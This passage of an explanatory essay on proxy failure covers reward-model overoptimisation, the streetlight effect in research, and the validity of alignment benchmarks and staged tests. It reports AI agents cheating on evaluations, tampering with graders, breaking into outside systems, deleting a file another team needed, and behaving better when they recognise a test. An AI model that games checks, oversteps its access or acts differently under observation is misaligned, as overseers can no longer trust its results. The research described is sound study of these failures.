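The best possible state has x and y both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Now suppose beauty is hard to measure, so people maximise x alone. The table starts from x = 3 and y = 3 and assumes that they use up spare resources before they cut y:

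| x (the proxy) | y | True value (x + y) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.2 | 0.70 | 4.90 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The first step raises x without lowering y and brings the total close to the best possible. After that, each gain in x lowers y by more than the one before, and the last quarter-point gain in x lowers y by two points. Someone who looked only at x would see steady improvement throughout.

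Suppose the world instead starts at x = 2 and y = 2, which is worth 4. Maximising x still leads to a state worth 4.25, but the gain is now only 0.25. Stopping at x = 4 and y = 2, which is worth 6, would have gained 2.

Neth uses this second start to criticise Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem, which gives conditions under which optimising a proxy is sure to do harm. Roughly, it requires that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. The harm can then be as large as you like, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. The example meets the requirement, but the final state is still better than the start because y cannot fall below 0. The requirement also excludes every case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get, although proxies can surely fail in such cases too.

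Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if, in every state with the highest achievable value, at least one attribute missing from the proxy is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then cannot lead to any of those states. Actual Balance is stronger and holds if some missing attribute is above its minimum today, and every achievable state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing. In the example, Minimal Balance holds from both starting points, but Actual Balance holds only from x = 3 and y = 3.

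Actual Balance seems a reasonable assumption for many real proxies. A university department that counts publications can probably gain by accepting slightly less significant papers, but no number of worthless papers would make the department better than it is now. Neither condition determines how soon the harm begins, so a proxy may be useful for years before it does harm.

One remedy is to keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can reach the best state if they regularly choose a new proxy made up of the attributes that currently matter most and least, and if the robot leaves all other attributes unchanged. Neth objects that this requires people to measure every attribute and its effect on the true value, and that anyone who could do this would not need a proxy. Using several proxies at once helps, but all of them may omit the same thing.

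Neth more modestly suggests "chill optimization", which means optimising the best available proxy until things get worse, then looking for a better one. People then need to know only whether the true value is rising or falling. Even this can be hard to tell, because the harm may be delayed or have another cause. For example, only a longer trial showed that the benefit of early zidovudine did not last. If an AI system does the optimising, it must also let people switch it off.

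### Reward models

AI developers want chatbots to give answers that people like, but they cannot ask people to rate every answer during training. They therefore train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and train the chatbot to score well on it. Researchers at OpenAI measured how far this training can go before the answers get worse (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*).

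Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used the results to train and test smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised a language model against each proxy in two ways and tracked the gold score. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model itself so that its answers score higher on the proxy.

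To measure the amount of optimisation, the team used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a statistic for how far the optimised model's answers have moved from the original model's. If d is its square root and R is the gain in the gold score, these curves fitted the results:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − β·d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β·log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. A higher α makes the early gain faster, and a higher β makes the gain run out sooner. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, and by d = 5 the answers are no better than the original model's. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per question, and the formula then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

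Larger reward models and more training data gave better gold scores. Optimisation achieved almost nothing when the reward model was trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Developers often add a penalty for moving far from the original model, but in this experiment the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier. Gao and colleagues warned that this finding might depend on their settings.

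They also used the four variants of Goodhart's law to interpret the curves. Random noise in the proxy would have slowed the rise in the gold score but could not have made it fall, so they attributed the fall mainly to extremal failure. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, a reward model may learn to give them higher scores, even at lengths where extra words no longer help. They did not expect adversarial failure, because their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, but they cautioned that the curves might no longer hold once models could.

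*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits newer training methods that use no separate reward model, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold score. Both experiments, however, used one AI model's judgment as a stand-in for what people want, so they leave out any failure caused by a difference between the two, such as raters preferring an answer that only looks right.

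Gao and colleagues also calculated what developers would gain by periodically collecting fresh ratings and training a new reward model. If developers split the same total distance d into k equal rounds, the final gold score rises by β·d·log k, assuming that α and β stay the same in every round. This is a practical way to change the proxy, and it works only because developers collect new ratings each time.

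### Models that cheat on tasks

Many of today's AI models work as agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, and developers often train them with automatic checks on the result. Unlike Gao and colleagues' models, an agent can pass such a check without doing the work, for example by finding the answers online or tampering with the grading software. Researchers call this reward hacking or cheating, but they don't necessarily mean that the model intends to deceive.

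The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in tests of hacking ability, in which a model must break into a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat. A Chinese news report by 茄子 (2026), *最新安全评估报告*, gives rates from 7.8% of attempts for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. In one case, the task was impossible to solve because AISI had set it up wrongly. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own systems.

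Cheating can make a test score a much worse measure of ability. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks and checked every run. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. The strictest instructions not to cheat reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more when told not to cheat, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test's infrastructure.

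On more ordinary tasks, the differences between models are very large. The security company Gray Swan published results for 20 models in December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes the test, which has 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. In one, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of files, and it deleted a large file that another team was still using. These are some of the rates, from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026):

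| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Cheating rates for three models from one developer range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so heavy cheating is not an inevitable result of training powerful models. AISI reached a similar conclusion from its own tests, in which more capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than others. It attributed much of the difference in cheating to how developers had trained the models.

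A low cheating rate describes only the tasks on which it was measured, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Researchers usually rely on human reviewers or other AI models to spot cheating, and both miss cases. To address this, Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, plants known loopholes in coding tasks so that software can detect when a model uses one.

The rate of cheating can also change greatly with the situation. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected.

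Cheating has also done damage outside the test environment. In July 2026, according to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a controlled test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a security evaluation. The website Reward Hacking in the Wild has collected 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving and classifies 217 of them as reward hacking. Nobody has verified these reports or knows how many tasks agents completed without misbehaving, so the reports can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave.

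### How much pressure a proxy can bear

However, proxy failure is often partial. John and colleagues chose the term by analogy with "market failure", which does not mean that markets achieve nothing. At the peak of Gao and colleagues' curves, the optimised model gave better answers than the original, although the proxy score exaggerated the improvement.

John and colleagues expect a proxy to diverge more from the goal when more depends on the score, and less when the proxy's failures harm whoever uses it. A company that rewards its staff for the wrong things loses money and may go out of business, and a peahen that picks mates by a misleading signal has weaker offspring. Public institutions often face less of this pressure, so they can keep a bad measure for a long time. Sometimes the scheme collapses, as in Hanoi, where the rat breeders released their animals when the city stopped paying.

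How far a proxy can safely be optimised depends on the proxy. Statins lowered LDL cholesterol much further than earlier treatments had, and patients lived longer. Weather forecasters have been raising their main score for decades, and the atmosphere doesn't change in response to how forecasts are scored. By contrast, raising haematocrit above the standard level in kidney patients increased deaths, even though higher haematocrit had been correlated with better outcomes.

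A proxy can withstand much less pressure when the people or systems it scores can change the score directly. In Vaid's experiments, just telling agents which work would be accepted led a third of them to cheat. In such cases, making the score harder to fake or checking the work itself may help more than reducing the pressure.

Optimising against a reward model helps only until the gold score peaks, and the position of that peak depends on the quality of the proxy. Gao and colleagues could find the peak because they had a gold score to compare with the proxy. A developer with only the proxy score sees it rise both before and after the peak.

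## Does it matter whether researchers keep the central question in view?

Researchers can miss their goal even when their information is accurate and nobody is gaming a score. A correct clue about a fairly good option can discourage them from looking for the best one, even though they all know a better one exists.

### The streetlight experiment

*The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with 200 students in a gem-hunting game. Groups of five players faced five mountains. Three hid a topaz, one a ruby and one a diamond, the most valuable gem. The players knew this, but not which gem was where. They took turns choosing a mountain and could see each other's choices, but they learned what the chosen mountains contained only after all five had chosen. Then they chose again, with the gems in the same places. Players earned the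 full value of the gem they found each time, even if others had chosen the same mountain. In most rounds, the researchers revealed the gem in one mountain at the start.

Suppose a topaz is worth 1, the ruby 5 and the diamond 10. Players who start with no information do best by spreading out over all five mountains. Each then earns (1 + 1 + 1 + 5 + 10) / 5 = 3.6 on average in the first period. By the second period everyone knows where the diamond is and earns 10, for a total of 13.6.

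Now suppose the players know from the start where the ruby is. A player who takes it twice earns 10. A player who tries one of the other four mountains has a one in four chance of finding the diamond and earning 20 over both periods. Otherwise the player gets a topaz, goes back to the ruby and earns 6. A lone explorer therefore earns 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 6 = 9.5 on average, half a point less than by taking the ruby twice. But exploring would raise the average earnings of each of the other four players by 1.25, because they could all move to the diamond if the explorer found it. The group would gain 4.5 points on average, yet no player has a selfish reason to be the explorer. If nobody explores, everyone earns 10 instead of 13.6.

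| Gem revealed at the start | Expected earnings in this example | Average earnings in the experiment, compared with no information |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6 | $13.70 |
| Topaz | 14.25 | $0.88 more |
| Ruby | 10 | $1.64 less |
| Diamond | 20 | $6.55 more |

The students behaved much as this reasoning predicts. When they knew where the ruby was, they earned 12% less, and the group's chance of finding the diamond fell by 48 percentage points, to about 50%.

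Clancy points out in *Prediction Technologies and Innovation* that the joke about the drunk makes little sense if the man is clear-headed, since he would know not to search near the lamp. The game shows how clear-headed people can still search there. The clue about the ruby was true, and every player knew that a diamond existed and wanted it. They stayed with the ruby because each would have had to pay for a search that mostly benefited the others.

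Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024) ran a new experiment for a later version of the paper. This time a computer drew the gems at random, so some rounds had no diamond. Revealing a ruby cut group earnings by about 5% and, in rounds that had a diamond, cut the chance of finding it by 56%. Revealing a topaz made no significant difference. The researchers also limited how many players could profit from the same mountain. With a limit of three, revealing the ruby no longer reduced earnings, though players still explored less. With a limit of one, revealing it had no significant effect.

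### Which human genes get studied

People have about 19,000 protein-coding genes, but most research concentrates on about 2,000 of them. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) gathered 430 chemical, physical and biological features of each gene and trained a model to predict how many papers had been published on it. The predictions correlated with the actual counts at 0.64, and a model with only 15 of the features did almost as well. Most of those 15 made a gene easy to study with the methods of the 1980s and 1990s, such as how abundant its protein is in cells. Genes described by 1991 make up 16% of the total but accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015.

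Importance only partly explains why scientists have studied these genes most. The most studied genes are three to five times as likely as the least studied to show genetic signs of importance, such as a link to a disease or trait, but they get 13 times the attention. The model could also predict how much the US National Institutes of Health spent on research into each gene, and adding what scientists knew about the gene's role in disease barely improved that prediction.

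Newer methods can test thousands of genes at once, so they could have drawn attention to neglected ones. Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, looked for the stage at which neglected genes drop out of research. In 148 studies of gene activity, the experiments picked out 18,295 genes, but the titles and abstracts named only 161 of them. An abstract has no room for thousands of names, but the few that scientists chose were mostly already well studied. Later papers that cited these studies named 692 of the genes, which were also unusually well studied. So the experiments did identify neglected genes, but scientists dropped them before or while writing up the results.

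It is hard to say why scientists choose familiar genes. Some may expect less interest in an obscure gene, although papers on little-studied genes have generally received more citations than others since 2001. Large-scale studies did not show this advantage. Other scientists may lack the materials to follow up an unfamiliar gene, or worry about their careers. Stoeger and colleagues found signs that studying obscure genes is risky for junior scientists. A scientist with any of these reasons may keep the disease in mind and still choose the familiar gene.

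The later paper by Hoelzemann and colleagues tested whether the pattern from their game also appears in genetics. One example is Tangier disease, which leaves people with very little HDL cholesterol. In 1982 researchers found a moderate link to the gene APOA1, and much of the later work followed that lead. They did not identify the real cause, mutations in ABCA1, until 1999. For Gardner syndrome, which causes growths in the colon, the early leads were all weak. Researchers searched more widely and found the responsible gene in 1991, after a similar number of publications.

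The team then compared thousands of diseases. If the best gene found by 2000 was moderately promising, researchers were less likely to find a strong one by 2019 than if all the early leads had been weak. The paper's introduction puts the difference at 16 percentage points and the average delay at 2.8 years, but the results section gives 11 points and 1.7 years. The effect disappeared in diseases that many scientists studied, as it had in the game when competition was strong.

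Early leads are not random, so the team also made use of scientists' tendency to start with human genes that have a counterpart in mice, which are cheaper to study. For some diseases, more of these convenient genes happen to be moderately promising, and breakthroughs for those diseases also came later. One weakness is that the database scores a gene partly by how many publications support its link to the disease, so a "breakthrough" in these data partly reflects how much attention the gene has received.

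A well-studied gene can also turn out to matter in an unexpected way. Dunham (2018), in *Human genes*, recalls working as a student on C4, a gene whose role in the immune system seemed well understood. Nearly 30 years later, other researchers showed that variants of C4 affect the risk of schizophrenia. Dunham still concludes that scientists should explore more of the neglected genes.

### The phage group

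In the late 1930s nobody knew what genes were made of or how they were copied. The physicist Max Delbrück thought that fruit flies, the usual subject of genetics, were too complicated for studying these questions. He turned to bacteriophages, or phages, viruses that infect bacteria. A phage does little except copy itself, and within about half an hour of infection the bacterium bursts and releases many new phages. Salvador Luria and Alfred Hershey joined him in the early 1940s, and the network around them became known as the phage group.

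Laboratories were using different phages, which made their results hard to compare. In 1944 Delbrück persuaded his colleagues to concentrate on seven phages that all infect the same strain of bacteria. This made it easier to build on each other's work, but all seven kill the cells they infect, so the choice excluded phages that can lie dormant inside a bacterium for many generations. Delbrück doubted that any phage did this. André Lwoff in Paris showed around 1950 that some do, and research on dormant phages later helped to explain how cells switch genes on and off.

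In 1952 Hershey and Martha Chase used phages to find out which part of the virus carries its genes. They labelled the DNA of some phages with radioactive phosphorus and the protein of others with radioactive sulphur. They let the phages infect bacteria, then used a kitchen blender to shake off whatever remained outside the cells. Most of the sulphur came off and most of the phosphorus stayed with the bacteria, which then produced new phages. This suggested that genes are made of DNA.

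Oswald Avery and his colleagues had already found evidence for this answer without phages in 1944, when they showed that DNA from one strain of pneumonia bacteria could permanently change another. But researchers continued to use phages to answer questions about genes. In the 1950s Seymour Benzer used them to show that a gene is divisible, because mutations can occur at many separate points within it. In 1961 Francis Crick, Sydney Brenner and their colleagues inserted extra letters into a phage gene. One or two extra letters destroyed its function, but three could restore it, which indicated that cells read DNA in groups of three letters.

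By then, some leading phage researchers were looking for a new system. Phages have no nerves and do not develop from an embryo, so they could not show how genes build an animal or affect its behaviour. Brenner wrote in 1963 that the classical problems of molecular biology were solved or soon would be, and he chose a tiny worm, *C. elegans*, for the next ones. Benzer went back to fruit flies, this time to study behaviour. Delbrück had left phages in the early 1950s for a fungus that grows towards light, hoping to learn how living things sense their surroundings. The worm and the fly became two of the most productive animals in biology, but research on the fungus never explained as much about the senses as phage research had about genes. Delbrück had kept his question in view both times, but that was not enough to make the fungus a good choice.

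### Computer chess

In the mid-1960s the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had to justify using expensive computer time to play chess, and he called the game the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence. *Drosophila* is the fruit fly that geneticists had studied since about 1910. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, explained the comparison in a lecture, *The Fruitfly on the Fly* (McCarthy, 1989). Elephants are more useful than fruit flies, but a laboratory can keep thousands of flies in a bottle and breed a new generation in two weeks.

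Chess had similar advantages. It has exact rules and a clear result, and most people thought that playing it well required intelligence. Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, adds that chess players already had a notation, many recorded games and a rating system, so programmers could measure every improvement. In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who aimed to simulate human thought, wrote that a program should make good moves for the right reasons.

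A different method, minimax, won. The program lists possible moves, the replies to them and so on for several turns, and gives each final position a score. It then assumes that each player will choose their own best move. Suppose White has two moves. After the first, Black can reach a position worth +3 or −1 to White, and after the second, +1 or +2. Black would choose −1 in the first case and +1 in the second, so White should play the second move.

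Minimax was easy to program, and it improved automatically as computers got faster. After a minimax program won the first American computer chess championships in the early 1970s, programmers almost completely abandoned methods that tried to pick out promising moves as people do. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could examine 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. IBM then took the machine apart and never explained its workings to researchers' satisfaction.

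McCarthy had noticed the problem years earlier. In 1974 Hans Berliner had published a chess position to show that programs needed an overall strategy. A person can see that White's king should walk around a wall of pawns and capture one, because Black's king has to stay behind to stop another pawn from becoming a queen. Berliner argued that a program looking five moves ahead, counting both players' moves, would miss this plan. At the 1989 computer chess championship, McCarthy asked several teams to try the position, and all their programs solved it by brute force within 20 seconds. The position could no longer be used to test whether a program had a strategy, because a fast enough search could solve it without one.

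In the lecture, McCarthy divided the people in computer chess into sportsmen and businessmen and complained that neither group published enough about its methods. After Deep Blue's victory, he wrote that the field had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding flies for races. They would have done some science, he wrote, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies". *Making Computer Chess More Scientific* (McCarthy, 1989) had proposed new kinds of competition as a remedy. But the existing tournaments offered publicity and prize money for winning, whatever the method.

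Programmers working on chess did develop alpha–beta pruning, a way to skip lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move, which also works in other games. Psychologists learned more from human players. In 1973 William Chase and Simon showed that chess masters remembered positions from real games much better than beginners did, but had little advantage when the pieces were placed at random. This suggested that masters recognise familiar patterns, which is very different from what minimax does.

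McCarthy thought Go would be a better test because it has far too many possible moves for brute force. He was right that Go would require a new approach, though he expected programs to divide the board into groups of stones and analyse each one. In 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo used neural networks that had learned to judge positions and suggest moves to beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. The Computer History Museum treats the victory as a sign of the rise of deep learning, the approach behind today's AI.

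DeepMind then brought the method back to chess. AlphaZero, given only the rules, learned by playing against itself and beat the strongest conventional program while examining about a thousandth as many positions. Kasparov wrote in 2018 that chess was still a laboratory of cognition. Ensmenger had written a few years before AlphaGo that computer chess, unlike fruit fly research, had no second act. With AlphaZero it had one, but the decisive ideas came from outside the chess tournaments.

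Whether chess was a diversion depends on the goal. In the 1970s, programs no longer had to resemble a human player to win, and chess became a diversion from Newell and Simon's question about human thought. But many of the programmers were hobbyists or worked for companies, and might never have studied the mind anyway. Chess looks less like a diversion if the goal was to build capable machines. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the AI researcher Richard Sutton argued that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat those built on human knowledge, and he used Deep Blue as an example. On that view, the chess programmers had discovered something important about AI that their critics disliked.

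### The case against steering by goals

Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, also AI researchers, argue in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015) that keeping an ambitious goal in view can be a mistake. The steps that lead to a great discovery usually don't resemble it, so people who choose only steps that look closer to the goal will miss them. For example, the engineers who developed vacuum tubes for radio were not trying to build a computer, but the first electronic computers used thousands of them.

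Their interest in this began with Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. The site showed several images, the visitor chose one they liked, and the program produced variations on it. Stanley once started from an alien face and ended up with a car, which he had not been trying to make, because the eyes had turned into wheels. When researchers later used a computer to try to evolve visitors' pictures again by selecting for resemblance to them, it usually failed.

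Lehman and Stanley had also published an experiment with simulated robots in a maze. In one version, the computer bred new robots from those that finished closest to the exit. In the other, it ignored the exit and bred from those that ended up somewhere new. In a hard maze, 3 of 40 attempts at breeding for closeness produced a robot that reached the exit, compared with 39 of 40 for novelty. The robots bred for closeness got stuck in dead ends near the exit because the route to it first led away.

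In the maze, distance to the exit was a misleading proxy. The measurement was accurate, but following it led robots into dead ends, much as the ruby kept players from the diamond. But the experiment doesn't show that goals are useless, because the researchers knew where the exit was and could tell when a robot had reached it, just as Stanley recognised the car when it appeared. When Lehman and Stanley opened the maze's outer wall, letting robots wander into empty space, the search for novelty mostly failed too. It had worked because the walls limited the number of new places to go.

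The historical examples are weaker evidence, because we remember the undirected work that led to computers and forget the undirected work that led nowhere. There are also strong counterexamples, such as weather forecasting, where researchers have pursued the same measurable goal for decades and come steadily closer to it. Stanley and Lehman accept that goals work well when they are modest enough that people can see how to reach them. Their argument fits best where nobody can tell which of today's projects leads towards the goal. A field in that situation probably does better if its members try different things, which would also have helped the players who knew where the ruby was.

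### Turning the question into choices

Keeping the central question in view did not help the players in the gem game, who all wanted the diamond. McCarthy kept the scientific question in view too, but the tournaments still rewarded faster searches. Many of the doctors who prescribed encainide and flecainide surely cared about survival as much as CAST's organisers did, but the organisers paid for a trial that counted deaths.

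This suggests that keeping the central question in view helps mainly by guiding what researchers choose to study and when they replace it. Delbrück chose phages because they might show what a gene is, and Brenner left them because they could not show how genes build a nervous system. Knowledge of the subject also matters. *Finding Diamonds in the Rough* (Tranchero, 2023) followed drug companies after academics published lists of genes that correlated with a disease. Over a third of the resulting patent applications were based on links that later, larger studies did not confirm. Companies that had already done research on a gene filed fewer applications and chose better leads. The amount of past research did not explain this difference, which seemed to depend on whether they could use basic science to judge a correlation. All of these companies wanted drugs that worked, so different aims are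 unlikely to explain why some chose better.

It is hard to show that keeping the question in view has any effect of its own, partly because historians often infer whether researchers did so from the outcome. A group that dropped its proxy at the right time, for example, looks as if it had remembered its purpose. Statements from the time are better evidence. In 1958 Newell and Simon wrote down what they expected to learn from chess, so others could later see that they weren't learning it from minimax. In 1963 Brenner wrote down why he wanted a new organism. He could switch to the worm himself, whereas nobody in computer chess could make the others stop playing for the trophy.

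## How well are the proxies used in alignment research tied to their target?

Alignment researchers want to know how AI systems will behave in real use, including systems more capable than any they can test today. They mostly study three proxies for this. Safety benchmarks score a model's responses to a fixed set of prompts, for example by how often it refuses requests for help with crimes. Staged tests put a model in an invented situation where it could do harm, such as an office where it learns from emails that an inspection will soon uncover its misconduct. Model organisms of misalignment are models that researchers have deliberately given a bad trait.

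| Proxy | What it stands for | Inference it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Safety benchmark | How much harm a model does in use | Answers to fixed prompts predict behaviour with real users, tools and long tasks |
| Staged test | What the model would do if the situation were real | The model acts the same way whether or not it suspects a test |
| Model organism | A model that picked up the trait in ordinary training | Whatever works on a planted trait also works on one that arose by itself |

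All of them also need an inference from the models available today to more capable ones.

### Safety benchmarks

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* Only 38% explicitly based their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. In 68%, the model answers just one prompt per test, although people hold long conversations with chatbots and give agents tasks that take hours. Most (81%) cover only risks their designers already knew about, and 79% reduce the result to a pass rate. Only 36 distinguish degrees of harm, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and advise readers to treat the counts as trends.

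These figures describe the benchmarks' design, so they can't show that the scores fail to predict harm. But Yu and colleagues also found that few designers had tried to calibrate their scores against anything outside the test. If a model's toxicity score falls by half, nobody knows whether its users encounter half as much harm.

As a partial remedy, Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's failure rate on a type of request by how common that request is in real conversations. They illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku, an older model from the company Anthropic. The last column below multiplies the failure rate (100% minus the refusal rate) by the share of real requests:

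| Type of request | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Expected failures per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence or extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,530 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,010 |

(Yu and colleagues print different results for the last two rows, but those results do not follow from their inputs.) The expected number of failures differs by a factor of about 800 between refusal rates of 98% and 85%, though the rates look fairly similar. The calculation assumes that real requests are as easy to refuse as the benchmark's, and it leaves out how bad each failure is.

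A benchmark score also belongs to a model, whereas people use a product built around the model. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write the behaviour of that product as

B = f(M, S, C)

M is the model, S is the surrounding software and instructions, and C is the context, such as who the users are and who supervises them. In one example, two clinics use the same model. One passes a doctor's question about a drug interaction straight to the model. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. The two products behave differently, and no test of the model alone could reveal the difference.

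Vishwarupe and colleagues also tested three leading models in four setups. Instructions to help users check answers raised one model to the top score for doing so but had no measurable effect on another, so developers can't assume that a setup's effect on one model will hold for others. None of the 16 benchmarks the team audited measured whether an answer helps the user check it.

Their argument is sound, but it doesn't establish how much the setup matters for the most dangerous behaviour. If a model refused to sabotage its developer's work in every setup anyone tried, M would be enough to predict the refusal. Also, several of the benchmarks in the audit measure general quality, such as which of two answers people prefer, so their gaps are weak evidence about safety tests.

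Many safety benchmarks describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) compares these benchmarks to personality questionnaires. An extraversion questionnaire has construct validity only if people who score high also behave like extraverts. Similarly, a safety benchmark of this kind has construct validity only if agents built on models that give safe answers also act safely.

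In one example, researchers use a questionnaire to tell a model in a few clear sentences that its developer will replace it tomorrow, and to ask whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent at work would get this news in one email among lunch plans, a fire safety policy and lists of files. Nobody would offer it two options, so it would have to notice the opportunity itself and then take many small steps, most of which would look harmless.

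Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite studies in which models refused harmful requests in a chat but carried out the same requests as agents. In another study they cite, a misaligned model given standard safety training behaved well in chat tests but still misbehaved on agent tasks. This evidence, which they call preliminary, shows that a model can look safer in chat than it is as an agent. Questionnaires could still rank models correctly if every model behaved worse by a similar amount as an agent, but the evidence does not show whether this is the case.

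Researchers have started to build more realistic tests. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tests models in 904 scenarios with several turns of conversation, simulated tools and users who apply pressure. People rated a sample of the scenarios 4.1 out of 5 for realism. An AI judge scored the models' behaviour, and its scores correlated at 0.84 with human scores. The judge and people agreed much less about exactly what a model had done wrong.

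Models that did well on one kind of behaviour mostly did well on the others too, which Petrova and Burden take as a sign of a general alignment factor, similar to general intelligence in people. Another possible reason, suggested by Campbell and Fiske's work on psychological tests, is that all the scores came from similar scenarios and the same judge. The realism check measured whether people found the scenarios realistic, but the models may be better than people at spotting a test. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 came top, with a pass rate of 90%.

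### Tests that a model can recognise

An AI model in a staged test reads the whole scenario before it acts, and if it recognises the test, it may act differently from how it would in real use. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Drug trials have a similar problem, because patients may feel better if they expect to. Researchers running a trial can give some patients a placebo and not tell any of them which treatment they got. They can also count deaths, which depend much less on what patients believe. Neither safeguard is available in a staged test of an AI model.

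Evaluation awareness can make a test score improve while the model's behaviour in real use stays the same. Suppose a model does harm in 5% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of the tests, the measured rate of harm is 0.2 × 5% = 1%. If the next version recognises 98% of them, the measured rate falls tenfold, to 0.1%, but the model still does harm in 5% of real situations.

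Models often write that they suspect they are being tested. Researchers could discard those runs, but this works only if models always mention their suspicion. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, a report on the model's safety, describes an experiment Anthropic ran before the model's 2025 release to detect suspicion that the model did not mention.

One of the tests had 100 invented scenarios in which the model could gain something by acting badly, for example by deleting evidence against itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted badly in none of them, but in more than 80% it said that the situation looked like a test. Anthropic had also used very similar scenarios in training.

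A language model represents the text it reads as long lists of numbers called activations. Certain directions in these numbers correspond to ideas. To find a direction for "this is fictional", for instance, the researchers subtracted the activations for a sentence announcing a real scenario from those for a sentence announcing a fictional one. They collected 14 directions related to fiction, fakery and testing. Then they reran the scenarios, each time pushing the model's activations away from one of these directions, which made the model treat the situation more as if it were real.

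Every direction made the model mention testing less often. Some also made it misbehave, in at most 8 to 9% of the scenarios. With most of the others, it misbehaved in 1 to 5% of scenarios or not at all. Pushing equally hard along ten random directions caused no misbehaviour, so the effect was not just the result of disturbing the model.

The rate of 8 to 9% is the highest of 14 results, so it is closer to a worst case than an estimate, although people often describe 8% as the true rate hidden behind a measured rate of 0%. The push may also have made the model's reasoning worse, or weakened its sense of right and wrong along with its suspicion. Anthropic considers the second unlikely but can't rule it out.

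The same experiment gives a rough idea of how much of the model's apparent improvement came from awareness. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of the 100 scenarios. On the worst reading, most of the improvement on this test disappeared when the researchers suppressed awareness. On a test of sabotage in AI research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in over 40% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none normally and in a few percent with awareness suppressed, so most of that improvement remained. On a test involving financial crimes, the rate stayed at zero throughout. These comparisons are imperfect because awareness may have lowered the older model's rates too.

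Anthropic found no sign that the model was trying to fool anyone, and suggests that suspecting a test may remind the model of its ethical principles. This is reassuring about the model's motives, but the test is misleading whatever those motives are. Fortune (2025) reports that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the model, could not rule out that the model's low rates of deception were partly due to its awareness of being tested.

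Later models show that the problem has not gone away:

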